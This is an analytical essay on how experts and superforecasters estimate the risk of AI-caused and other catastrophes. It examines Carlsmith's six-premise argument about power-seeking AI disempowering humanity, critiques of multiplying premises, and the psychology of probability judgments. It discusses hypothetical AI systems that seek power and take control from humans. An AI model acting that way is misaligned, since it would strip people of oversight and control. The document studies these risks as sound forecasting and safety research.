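An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Deciding what to do next, as a nurse or a manager must, is also a task. A job may involve more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for those decisions, but it's difficult to see how machines could need another seventy years for that.

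Respondents who got the version about occupations were also asked about particular jobs first, and had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who pictures general progress in AI. As in the extinction questions, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one version, so we can't use the gap to count how many individuals are incoherent. But the groups are comparable and the gap has appeared in three surveys, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

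These forecasts are all outdated. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. A safety case that relied on the occupation question would have had to revise its timeline much more than one that relied on the task question, even though both shifts were reactions to the same year of AI progress.

### Asking for shares, with room for "other"

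In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used a design that rules out this kind of mismatch. They asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios had caused it, and 75 responded. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system taking over, a more gradual loss of influence to AI systems, war, and deliberate misuse. Respondents could also choose "other".

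The answers are shares of one total, so they have to sum to 100%, and the residual, "other", gets its own number. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers. As a group, they gave "other" a weight of the same order as the named scenarios. If the five named scenarios and "other" had received equal weight, the residual would have been about 17%. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 imply a residual of 53%, if we read the whole gap as a residual.

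Although one of these figures concerns causes of AI catastrophe and the other concerns causes of extinction in general, the comparison suggests that people who have to state a residual directly don't choose anything close to half. It also suggests that people who study the well-known scenarios professionally think a safety case covering only those scenarios would miss a substantial part of the risk.

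The design can't detect a mistake in the total. If an expert says that misuse accounts for 20% of the risk, their estimates will be coherent whether the total is 1% or 50%. Forcing the parts to fit may also hide a conflict between the expert's own estimates, which they would have noticed if they had estimated misuse separately and got more than the total allowed.

### More recent panels

Most newer studies look at a single danger in more detail. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% per year, or 1.5% if AI models matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems.

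At 0.3% per year, the risk over 28 years is about 8%. That is hard to reconcile with the estimates of zero that the tournament's biorisk experts gave for bioweapons with the same death toll by 2050, although the newer question also counts accidents. The newer question also asked for an annual probability instead of an expected number of events, which may explain the difference. The 2025 study didn't ask for an overall risk from all causes, so its estimates can't be checked against a total.

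A nuclear risk study that the Institute published in 2024 with the Open Nuclear Network allows one comparison with the tournament. Superforecasters in the newer study gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The tournament's threshold is about eighty times higher, yet its probability is almost twice as large. The five extra years can't explain this unless the risk is heavily concentrated in them. The panels consisted of different people at different times, so views may have changed, but Russia's war in Ukraine was under way during both.

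The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Its first reports concentrated on AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects. They are much better evidence of what experts now expect from AI than anything from 2022, but they didn't pair an estimate of the total risk of catastrophe with estimates for its causes. It is therefore unknown whether today's experts would produce the same gap as the tournament's superforecasters. The panel could find out by asking the same people for both kinds of estimate in one of its surveys.

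## Do chains of premises give the same answer as a direct estimate?

An analyst can divide a single route to catastrophe into steps that all have to happen and multiply their probabilities, rather than adding up separate causes. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this for the worry that AI systems will take power from humans, and arrives at about 5%. More than thirty other people have since estimated the probabilities of his steps. Most of them also gave an overall estimate, so we can check whether it matches the product of their step estimates.

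### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they would gain from power over people. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

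| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
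| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

He describes all these numbers as unstable. The product is about 1% with his lowest plausible values and about 40% with his highest. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which AI seizes power even though one of the premises is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. A direct estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI should include those cases, so it should be slightly higher than the product.

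Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. It leaves out the need for strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer version and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least the longer version's 5.1%, but the product is 4.6%. The two estimates are incoherent, but only trivially, since raising the last figure from 20% to 23% would fix the problem.

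### What other people answered

The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates between 0.00002% and more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest estimate and explained it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave 30%.

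Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, also agreed to pay the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 of them answered the questions individually. Joined by other superforecasters, they then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and the panel gave its final forecasts in May 2023. The table shows the panel's medians for both rounds.

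| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland | Panel, 2022 | Panel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 85% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 80% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
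| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 30% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure stated | 5% | over 77% | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |

By 2023, the panel's probabilities for the first three premises multiplied to twice Carlsmith's figure, while those for the last three multiplied to about a fiftieth of his. Part of the gap on the last three is a disagreement about ethics, since the sixth premise concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently.

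The panel's final overall figure, 1%, is almost five times the product of its median estimates for the premises. It is even higher than the 0.5% that the first five premises give for disempowerment, although the catastrophe requires disempowerment. One person who gave these answers would be contradicting themselves, but a panel's medians need not be consistent when multiplied or added, even if each member's answers are. In the first round, the product was three times as high as the median overall figure, so the final gap doesn't show that multiplying premises produces low answers.

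In the individual forecasts from 2022, about twelve of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall risk that matches the product of their probabilities for the six premises, so they had probably just multiplied. Two others gave an overall risk far above their product. One gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, and the other gave 15% when it was 0.4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve original reviewers, put the overall risk at 65%, although his premise probabilities multiply to 44%.

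Good Judgment's survey also asked the superforecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. But Good Judgment first explained why a chain of premises might bias estimates downwards, which suggested an answer. The respondents had also just worked through all six premises, so their "direct" judgment could hardly be independent of them. It would have been better to ask a random half of the panel for the overall probability before showing them any premises.

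### Do the panel's other forecasts contradict its 1%?

The same panel gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Assuming that it did, the panel gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's scenario.

The two figures are compatible because the 2.4% covers another 130 years and doesn't require the six premises to hold. If all of the 1% falls in futures with AGI by 2070, it accounts for 2.5 of the 6 percentage points of risk in those futures, and the other 3.5 points come later or by different routes. That seems reasonable for a panel that gave AGI only a 12% chance of arriving by 2043, since most of the systems it expected would have less than 27 years to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

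However, 0.2% would pass the same test. It would only mean that more of the risk came after 2070, so we can't use these answers to judge whether the panel's product or its overall figure is better.

The panel also gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether they differ enough to justify the gap. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so it could arrive well before a system that can do everything.

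### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages Trump needed to get through and given each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of stages.

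- They don't update enough on the earlier stages. Someone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world where Trump has already won four times, and in that world he is a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every additional stage lowers the result.

After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method still gave him only a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A single event can't show that the method usually fails, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

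Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's report. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ premises, their answer drifts towards $1/2^n$, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-premise format. His own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

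That effect is small compared with the eightfold difference between 12.5% and 1.6%. Carlsmith's own two versions differ by only half a percentage point, but he deliberately made them consistent, so they aren't much of a test either. Lifland used all six premises and still reached 30%, because he was willing to assign 90% to a premise when he thought it was justified.

### The objection, premise by premise

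The first premise isn't conditional on any earlier step, so Soares's 85% just means he expected powerful AI sooner than Carlsmith did. The second adds little to the difference between their estimates, since both think people will want such systems once they can build them.

The third premise matters more. Soares gives it 90% because he thinks researchers are nowhere near understanding AI systems well enough to make them reliably defer to humans. Carlsmith gives it 40%, partly because training against visible power-seeking might work fairly well. They disagree about AI, and a shorter chain of premises wouldn't settle that.

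On the fourth, Lifland argues that the wording makes people think about whether one system will go wrong. To avoid catastrophe, the world has to reach a state where no developer will deploy a dangerous system, which is much harder when there are many developers. Lifland would rather estimate the probability of reaching that state. Carlsmith agrees that it is necessary but thinks estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

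The fifth premise may be the clearest case where an estimate doesn't properly account for the earlier premises being true. Soares argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. If so, the fifth premise is usually true when the fourth is, and Carlsmith's estimate of 40% is far too low. Carlsmith expects smaller disasters to provoke a strong reaction, such as research bans, but he accepts part of the point and writes that he has considered raising his estimate to reflect a greater correlation.

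We can use the reviewers' answers to see how much such correlations might matter. Nine of the twelve gave a number for every premise. If we average their answers to each premise and multiply the averages, we get 5.6%. If we multiply each reviewer's answers first and then average the nine products, we get 11.2%.

As in the ransomware model, the order of averaging and multiplying matters, here because reviewers who worry about one premise tend to worry about the others. Suppose an outsider thinks each of the nine reviewers is equally likely to have the right model of the world, and so gives the fifth premise their average probability, 53%. If the first four premises turned out to be true, the more worried reviewers would be more likely to be right, and the outsider should raise the 53% to 74%.

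An outsider who forgot to update in this way would underestimate the risk by half. That supports Soares's explanation of how chains go wrong, but a factor of two is far too small to explain the difference between 5% and 77%. Most of the difference comes from his different views about AI. His answers to the third and fifth premises alone raise the product more than fivefold, and he supports both with arguments that don't depend on the format.

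Carlsmith's general reply is that some claims consist of many separate conditions. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of those conditions. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the claim requires, and that a hidden factor that makes several steps more likely should be its own premise. He suggests fast AI progress and the general incompetence of institutions as possible factors, but sees little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives. He also points out that people who estimate the risk directly can overlook how many things have to happen.

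### Is survival the outcome that needs everything to go right?

Carlsmith also stated his argument in positive terms, so that people who like to sound sceptical wouldn't automatically favour low risk. In that version, humanity avoids this catastrophe if any of the six premises is false, and the chance of that is about 95%. Soares objects that this leaves the structure unchanged, because catastrophe still requires all six premises to be true.

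Soares proposes a chain for survival instead. Humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75%), and a research community that handles it competently (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses the numbers only as an illustration, but they show how the choice of chain can determine which outcome looks unlikely.

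The two chains can't both give the total probability of their outcomes. Either catastrophe or survival has to happen, but if their probabilities are 5% and 22.5%, they add up to only 27.5%. Each product leaves out the cases where its outcome happens in another way. Carlsmith's reply focuses on this gap in the survival chain, since humanity could surely survive without all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

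Suppose that survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise. The total is then 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or about 61%. If that 50% were 90%, the total would be about 92%. The chance of survival when a condition fails matters more here than the three probabilities in the chain, and Soares's example doesn't give it. The corresponding gap is smaller for Carlsmith's chain, because it is hard to describe an AI takeover in which nobody has built capable systems and humans haven't lost power.

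Listing alternatives can inflate a risk estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If an analyst lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each at least 5% out of reluctance to go lower, the total is at least 40%. Safety cases are open to this mistake and the opposite one, because dividing the risk into more pathways tends to raise the total, while dividing a pathway into more steps tends to lower that pathway's estimate.

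### Testing estimates against forecasts of AGI

A conditional forecast can also reveal what someone must believe about its condition. If $C$ is catastrophe and $A$ is the arrival of AGI, the law of total probability implies that

$$P(C) \ge P(C \mid A)\,P(A), \quad\text{so}\quad P(A) \le \frac{P(C)}{P(C \mid A)}$$

After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, its organisers surveyed participants on the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arisen by 2070. Hadshar reports the median answers alongside the same people's median tournament forecasts. (These medians differ from those given earlier because not everybody completed the survey.) The survey also asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, which Hadshar gives in a separate article on AI timelines.

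| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Highest probability of AGI by 2070 that fits | 22.5% | 33% |
| Probability of AGI by 2070 in the survey | 13% | 20% |
| Implied extinction risk without AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

Both groups pass the test. The last row follows from the others and also looks sensible, since AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100.

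The answers are no longer consistent if we use the tournament's own AGI forecasts. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system by 2060, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2070. Combined with a 1% risk given AGI, that would make the overall risk at least 0.5%, more than twice the stated 0.225%. The AI experts gave a 46% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, which is already above their limit of 33% for 2070.

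The definitions explain much of this. The survey's definition required AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or a comparable transformation of society. In the tournament, an advanced system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game. Somebody could easily expect AI to meet the tournament's definition much sooner than the survey's. The groups also differed, since 78 superforecasters completed the survey but only about 30 answered the tournament's AGI questions, and the Bostrom figure comes from five AI experts.

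Medians can be coherent even if each person's answers are not. The two extinction questions also differ slightly, because the survey's conditional question did not specify a cause and the tournament's question specified AI. If 0.2 points of the superforecasters' 1% came from other causes, their limit for AGI would rise from 22.5% to 28%.

Leaving out a condition can also distort a comparison between two risks. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A summary divided the second figure by the first and concluded that takeover made up about two thirds of AI risk. But only the 38% estimate assumes that AGI arrives. Samotsvety gave AGI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, so the risk of takeover given AGI was about 31%, or roughly four fifths of the total. The summary's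 author accepted this correction from a reader. The corrected share is still approximate, because one figure assumes AGI by 2070 and the other by 2100.

### Froolow's 1.6%

In 2022, a writer using the name Froolow argued that forecasters should use the whole range of plausible values for each premise instead of a single number. Froolow surveyed people about a chain like Carlsmith's and combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts, each representing a world we might live in. In about 33% of these worlds the risk of catastrophe was below 1%, and in about 8% it was above 35%.

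Froolow summarised the worlds with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same worlds is 9.65%, so the choice of average changes the answer sixfold with the same premises.

Critics replied that the arithmetic mean is the right one for betting. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you face a game that you win 1% of the time or one that you win 49% of the time. Before the toss, your chance of winning is 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you gain $5 per game on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would refuse to play.

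The geometric mean also depends on how an analyst describes the uncertainty. A 10% risk could consist of equal chances of a 19% risk and a 1% risk, or of a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. The arithmetic mean is 10% in both cases, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of 4.6% in the first and 0.3% in the second.

Froolow answered that both averages are only summaries, and that the full distribution matters more for deciding what to do. Some people also defend the geometric mean as a way to pool several experts' opinions about one probability, but that is a different problem. If the synthetic forecasts represent possible worlds, then by the law of total probability the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, 9.65%. Froolow's distribution may still be useful, but it doesn't support a headline figure of 1.6%.

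### Conditional trees

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by estimating the risk both when a condition holds and when it fails. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a method for this at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

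Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise the risk to 4% if it happened. The risk without the event must then be 0.67%, by the law of total probability. If the forecaster also says 1% for that case, the answers are incoherent, and an interviewer can ask which one to change. A chain of premises lacks this check because the forecaster doesn't estimate the risk in cases where a premise is false.

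McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by how much each answer is expected to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, with a maximum score of 100%. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. Another, which scored 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take basic freedoms from many people in a country by 2030, for instance by keeping more than 5% of adults from voting. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.3%. For events up to 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

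With eight forecasters, some of whom answered very quickly, the exact scores don't mean much. The experts' combined trees also don't represent any one person's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues took the experts' average extinction risk of 17% and multiplied it by the average proportional change for each event, because different experts had answered different questions. This method can produce an incoherent tree even when each expert's answers are coherent.

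McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters once questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they predicted. Yudkowsky's first criticism implies that they will change their estimates more than they predicted, because people underestimate how much a surprise would change their minds.

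## Why do people's component and overall judgments disagree?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people's estimate for a whole depends on how it is divided into parts. Most of their theories predict that separate estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. This could explain why AI researchers gave loss of control a higher probability than the broader risk that includes it, but not why the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave an overall estimate of extinction risk by 2100 that was about twice the sum of their estimates for separate causes.

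### What people leave out of "all other problems"

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978, in which college students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, and the students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Two other groups saw trees without three of the six named branches. The researchers warned all three groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

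| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree 1 (29) | Pruned tree 2 (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "other" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

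The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree, but "other" rose by only about six percentage points, and the students assigned the rest to the branches still shown.

Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience made the same mistake, putting "other" at 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That slightly understates the mechanics' advantage, because they moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

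In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A short list can therefore lower people's estimates of both the residual and the total, so a reviewer who reads a developer's list of pathways before estimating the overall risk may give figures that are coherent but too low. Asking reviewers to estimate the risk from unlisted pathways is still worthwhile, but their estimates will probably be too low.

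In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the mistake. The first is availability. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and unnamed causes don't come to mind easily. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone who no longer sees an ignition branch might count a loose wire as a battery problem. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

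Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear, but credibility explained none of the underestimate. A safety case can reduce the ambiguity with a rule for assigning catastrophes to pathways, but that rule won't help anyone think of a pathway that isn't on the list.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler turned such findings into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ depends on how much support, or evidence, each description brings to mind:

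$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

"A catastrophe caused by AI" is what Brenner and Koehler call an implicit disjunction, because it covers several possibilities without listing them. "A catastrophe caused by misuse of AI or by loss of control" is an explicit one. Replacing the first kind of description with the second is called unpacking, and the theory says that it usually increases support:

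$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \lor A_2) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Support theory originally held that the support people give to "A or B" equals the sum of the support they give to A and B when judging each separately. In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the first to be smaller, because people may mentally repack the two parts into one category, or start from one part and adjust too little for the other.

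Suppose an expert gives "no AI catastrophe" 95 units of support and "an AI catastrophe" 5, and so judges the risk to be 5%. Asked about misuse alone, the expert thinks of more detailed evidence and gives misuse 4 units against 95, or about 4%. The same happens for loss of control, so the two parts add up to about 8%.

Tversky and Koehler found differences of this size for familiar events. Students put the share of deaths due to natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% and 53%.

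The theory also predicts that judgments of an event and its opposite will add up to 100%, and the experiments in *Support Theory* confirm this. A consistency check that only compares the probability of catastrophe with the probability of no catastrophe could therefore miss the problem. Asking experts for frequencies, such as how many of 1,000 similar deployments would end in a catastrophe, should help somewhat, since the effect was weaker for frequencies.

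### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005) offer a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every category on offer the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The answer therefore depends on how many categories there are, which they call partition dependence. A simple way to write this for one of $n$ categories is

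$$\text{judged probability} = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $p$ is what the person would say without the bias and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull.

Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. In earlier experiments in 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich produced it by changing only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week leads people to think of two cases, which pulls their answers towards one half. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday leads them to think of seven days, which pulls their answers towards one seventh.

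Ding and Feldman repeated most of those experiments with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025). They found the bias again in several scenarios, but it was weaker, and they describe the replication as mostly successful. FORRT's replication database entry, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect looks real but smaller than the original experiments suggested.

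Partition dependence can make the sum of the component estimates higher or lower than the overall estimate. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10% and an expert believes that each of three mutually exclusive causes has a 1% probability, for a total of 3%.

| How the analyst asks about the causes | Sum of the three causes | Total from a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate yes/no questions | 17.7% | 7.7% |
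| One form with ten possible outcomes, including the three causes | 5.7% | 7.7% |

Yes/no questions pull people's estimate for each cause towards 50%, so the sum of the three estimates includes this bias three times, while the total includes it only once. A form listing ten outcomes pulls the estimate for each cause towards 10%, and the total exceeds the sum. The tournament used a separate question for each cause, so the pull towards 10% can't explain why its total was too high.

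*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* also models a person's answer as a combination of their real beliefs and a constant pull. If two questions offer the same number of categories, the pull is equal in both, and an analyst can remove it by subtracting one answer from the other. This works only to the extent that the pull is constant.

### Could it all be noise?

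Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow probability theory but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates an event's probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability $d$. Misreading pushes low probabilities up, because there are more non-events to mistake for events. The average estimate is

$$\bar P_E(A) = P(A) + d - 2d\,P(A)$$

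If $d$ is 5%, people would on average estimate a 10% event at 14% and a 90% event at 86%. For $n$ mutually exclusive events, the sum of the separate estimates exceeds the estimate of their total probability by $(n-1)d$ on average. The excess would be 10 percentage points for three pathways and 95 for twenty.

The formula is the same as a pull towards 50% with $\lambda = 2d$, so average answers to yes/no questions can't distinguish noise from partition dependence. But the noise account makes a distinctive prediction about combinations of judgments. Probability theory requires that

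$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

and in this expression the average effect of noise cancels. Costello and Watts found that people's answers came strikingly close to zero on average, even when the individual judgments were biased. It would be quite a coincidence if several unrelated rules of thumb produced biases that cancelled so neatly.

Noise can also make one person rate a narrow risk above the broader risk that includes it. In the model, this happens more often the closer the two probabilities are, up to half the time. If an expert thinks nearly all AI risk comes from loss of control, but gives a lower figure for overall risk than for loss of control, the discrepancy may just be random error that asking twice would reveal. Asking repeatedly wouldn't remove the $(n-1)d$ excess, though, because it is a shift in the average.

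The noise model explains the surveys of AI researchers less well. When the surveys asked about inability to control AI, the group's average for this narrow risk was higher than its average for the broader one, which noise alone can't cause. Chance may have contributed, but unpacking better explains the direction of the difference. Crupi and Tentori (2016) also dispute the noise account of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone.

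Tiny probabilities are another difficulty. If $d$ is 1%, even an impossible event gets an average estimate of 1%, but superforecasters typically put AI extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

### How much the answer format matters

The largest shifts in risk estimates come from how people have to answer. The public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute added examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

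In an older experiment, which Slovic and colleagues credit to Fischhoff and MacGregor, four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. Only the question differed between groups, and the experimenters converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| Condition | Actual | Asked how many survived | Asked for the death rate | Asked how many died | Asked for survivors per death |
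|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 37,500 | 21,749 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 |
| Heart attacks | 16,250 | 27,477 | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 |
| Car accidents | 2,500 | 6,813 | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 800 | 5,666 | 487 | 101 | 52 |

The highest estimate for heart attacks is about 210 times the lowest, although all four questions ask for the same information. Anyone preparing a safety case should therefore ask for the component estimates and the total in the same format.

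### When the total exceeds its parts

Totals that are too high for their parts occur in judgments other than forecasts of extinction. Slovic and colleagues also report people's estimates of how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Some of these causes belong to broader categories on the same list, so we can compare each one's judged share of its category with its actual share.

| Category | Named parts | Parts as a share of the judged total | Parts as a share of the actual total |
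|---|---|---|---|
| All cancer | Leukaemia, breast, lung, stomach | 41% | 66% |
| All accidents | Motor vehicles, falls, drowning, fire, poisoning, firearms, electrocution | 58% | 83% |
| All disease | Heart disease, cancer, stroke | 86% | 73% |

For cancer and accidents, the estimated total exceeds the sum of the parts by much more than the causes missing from the list justify, while for disease the parts sum to more than the total. These estimates are geometric means across many people, which needn't add up, and participants knew the true figure for motor vehicle deaths, which may have raised their total for accidents. Still, the pattern doesn't fit a theory in which unpacking always makes the parts too large.

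One possible reason is that people know a category is large but can't recall much about its members. People estimated that accidental falls caused about 2,700 deaths a year, when the real figure was about 17,400. An AI expert might likewise find each extinction scenario unconvincing and give it a very low probability, while still believing that something could well go wrong.

Support theory originally implied that people's estimates for two complementary possibilities add up to 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found sums below 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) reports sums both below and above 100%, and extends the theory to allow for them. Idson and colleagues conclude that people process evidence for the possibility they are asked about differently from evidence for its alternative. If people neglect the alternative's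 weaknesses, both possibilities can look improbable.

The choice of examples also affects probability judgments. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual members lowered its judged probability. Naming pneumonia and cirrhosis as examples of fatal diseases could make people think of a narrower category than "disease" alone does. A safety case that lists only exotic pathways might therefore make readers less worried than one with no list.

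These effects could have raised the superforecasters' total relative to its parts, but nobody has tested whether they did. The use of medians and the missing causes may explain the gap even if no individual's judgment was biased. If bias did cause the gap, the psychological research doesn't show whether to trust the total or the parts. People can overestimate the total because of a vague sense that something will go wrong, or underestimate the parts because they fail to imagine how.

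### Does breaking a question into parts improve accuracy?

Coherence and accuracy are separate, so the best test of decomposition (breaking a question into parts) uses questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) did this by reanalysing two older studies in which people estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying several components. Decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but not on six others. New experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, showed the same pattern. For ordinary quantities, decomposition often made the answers worse.

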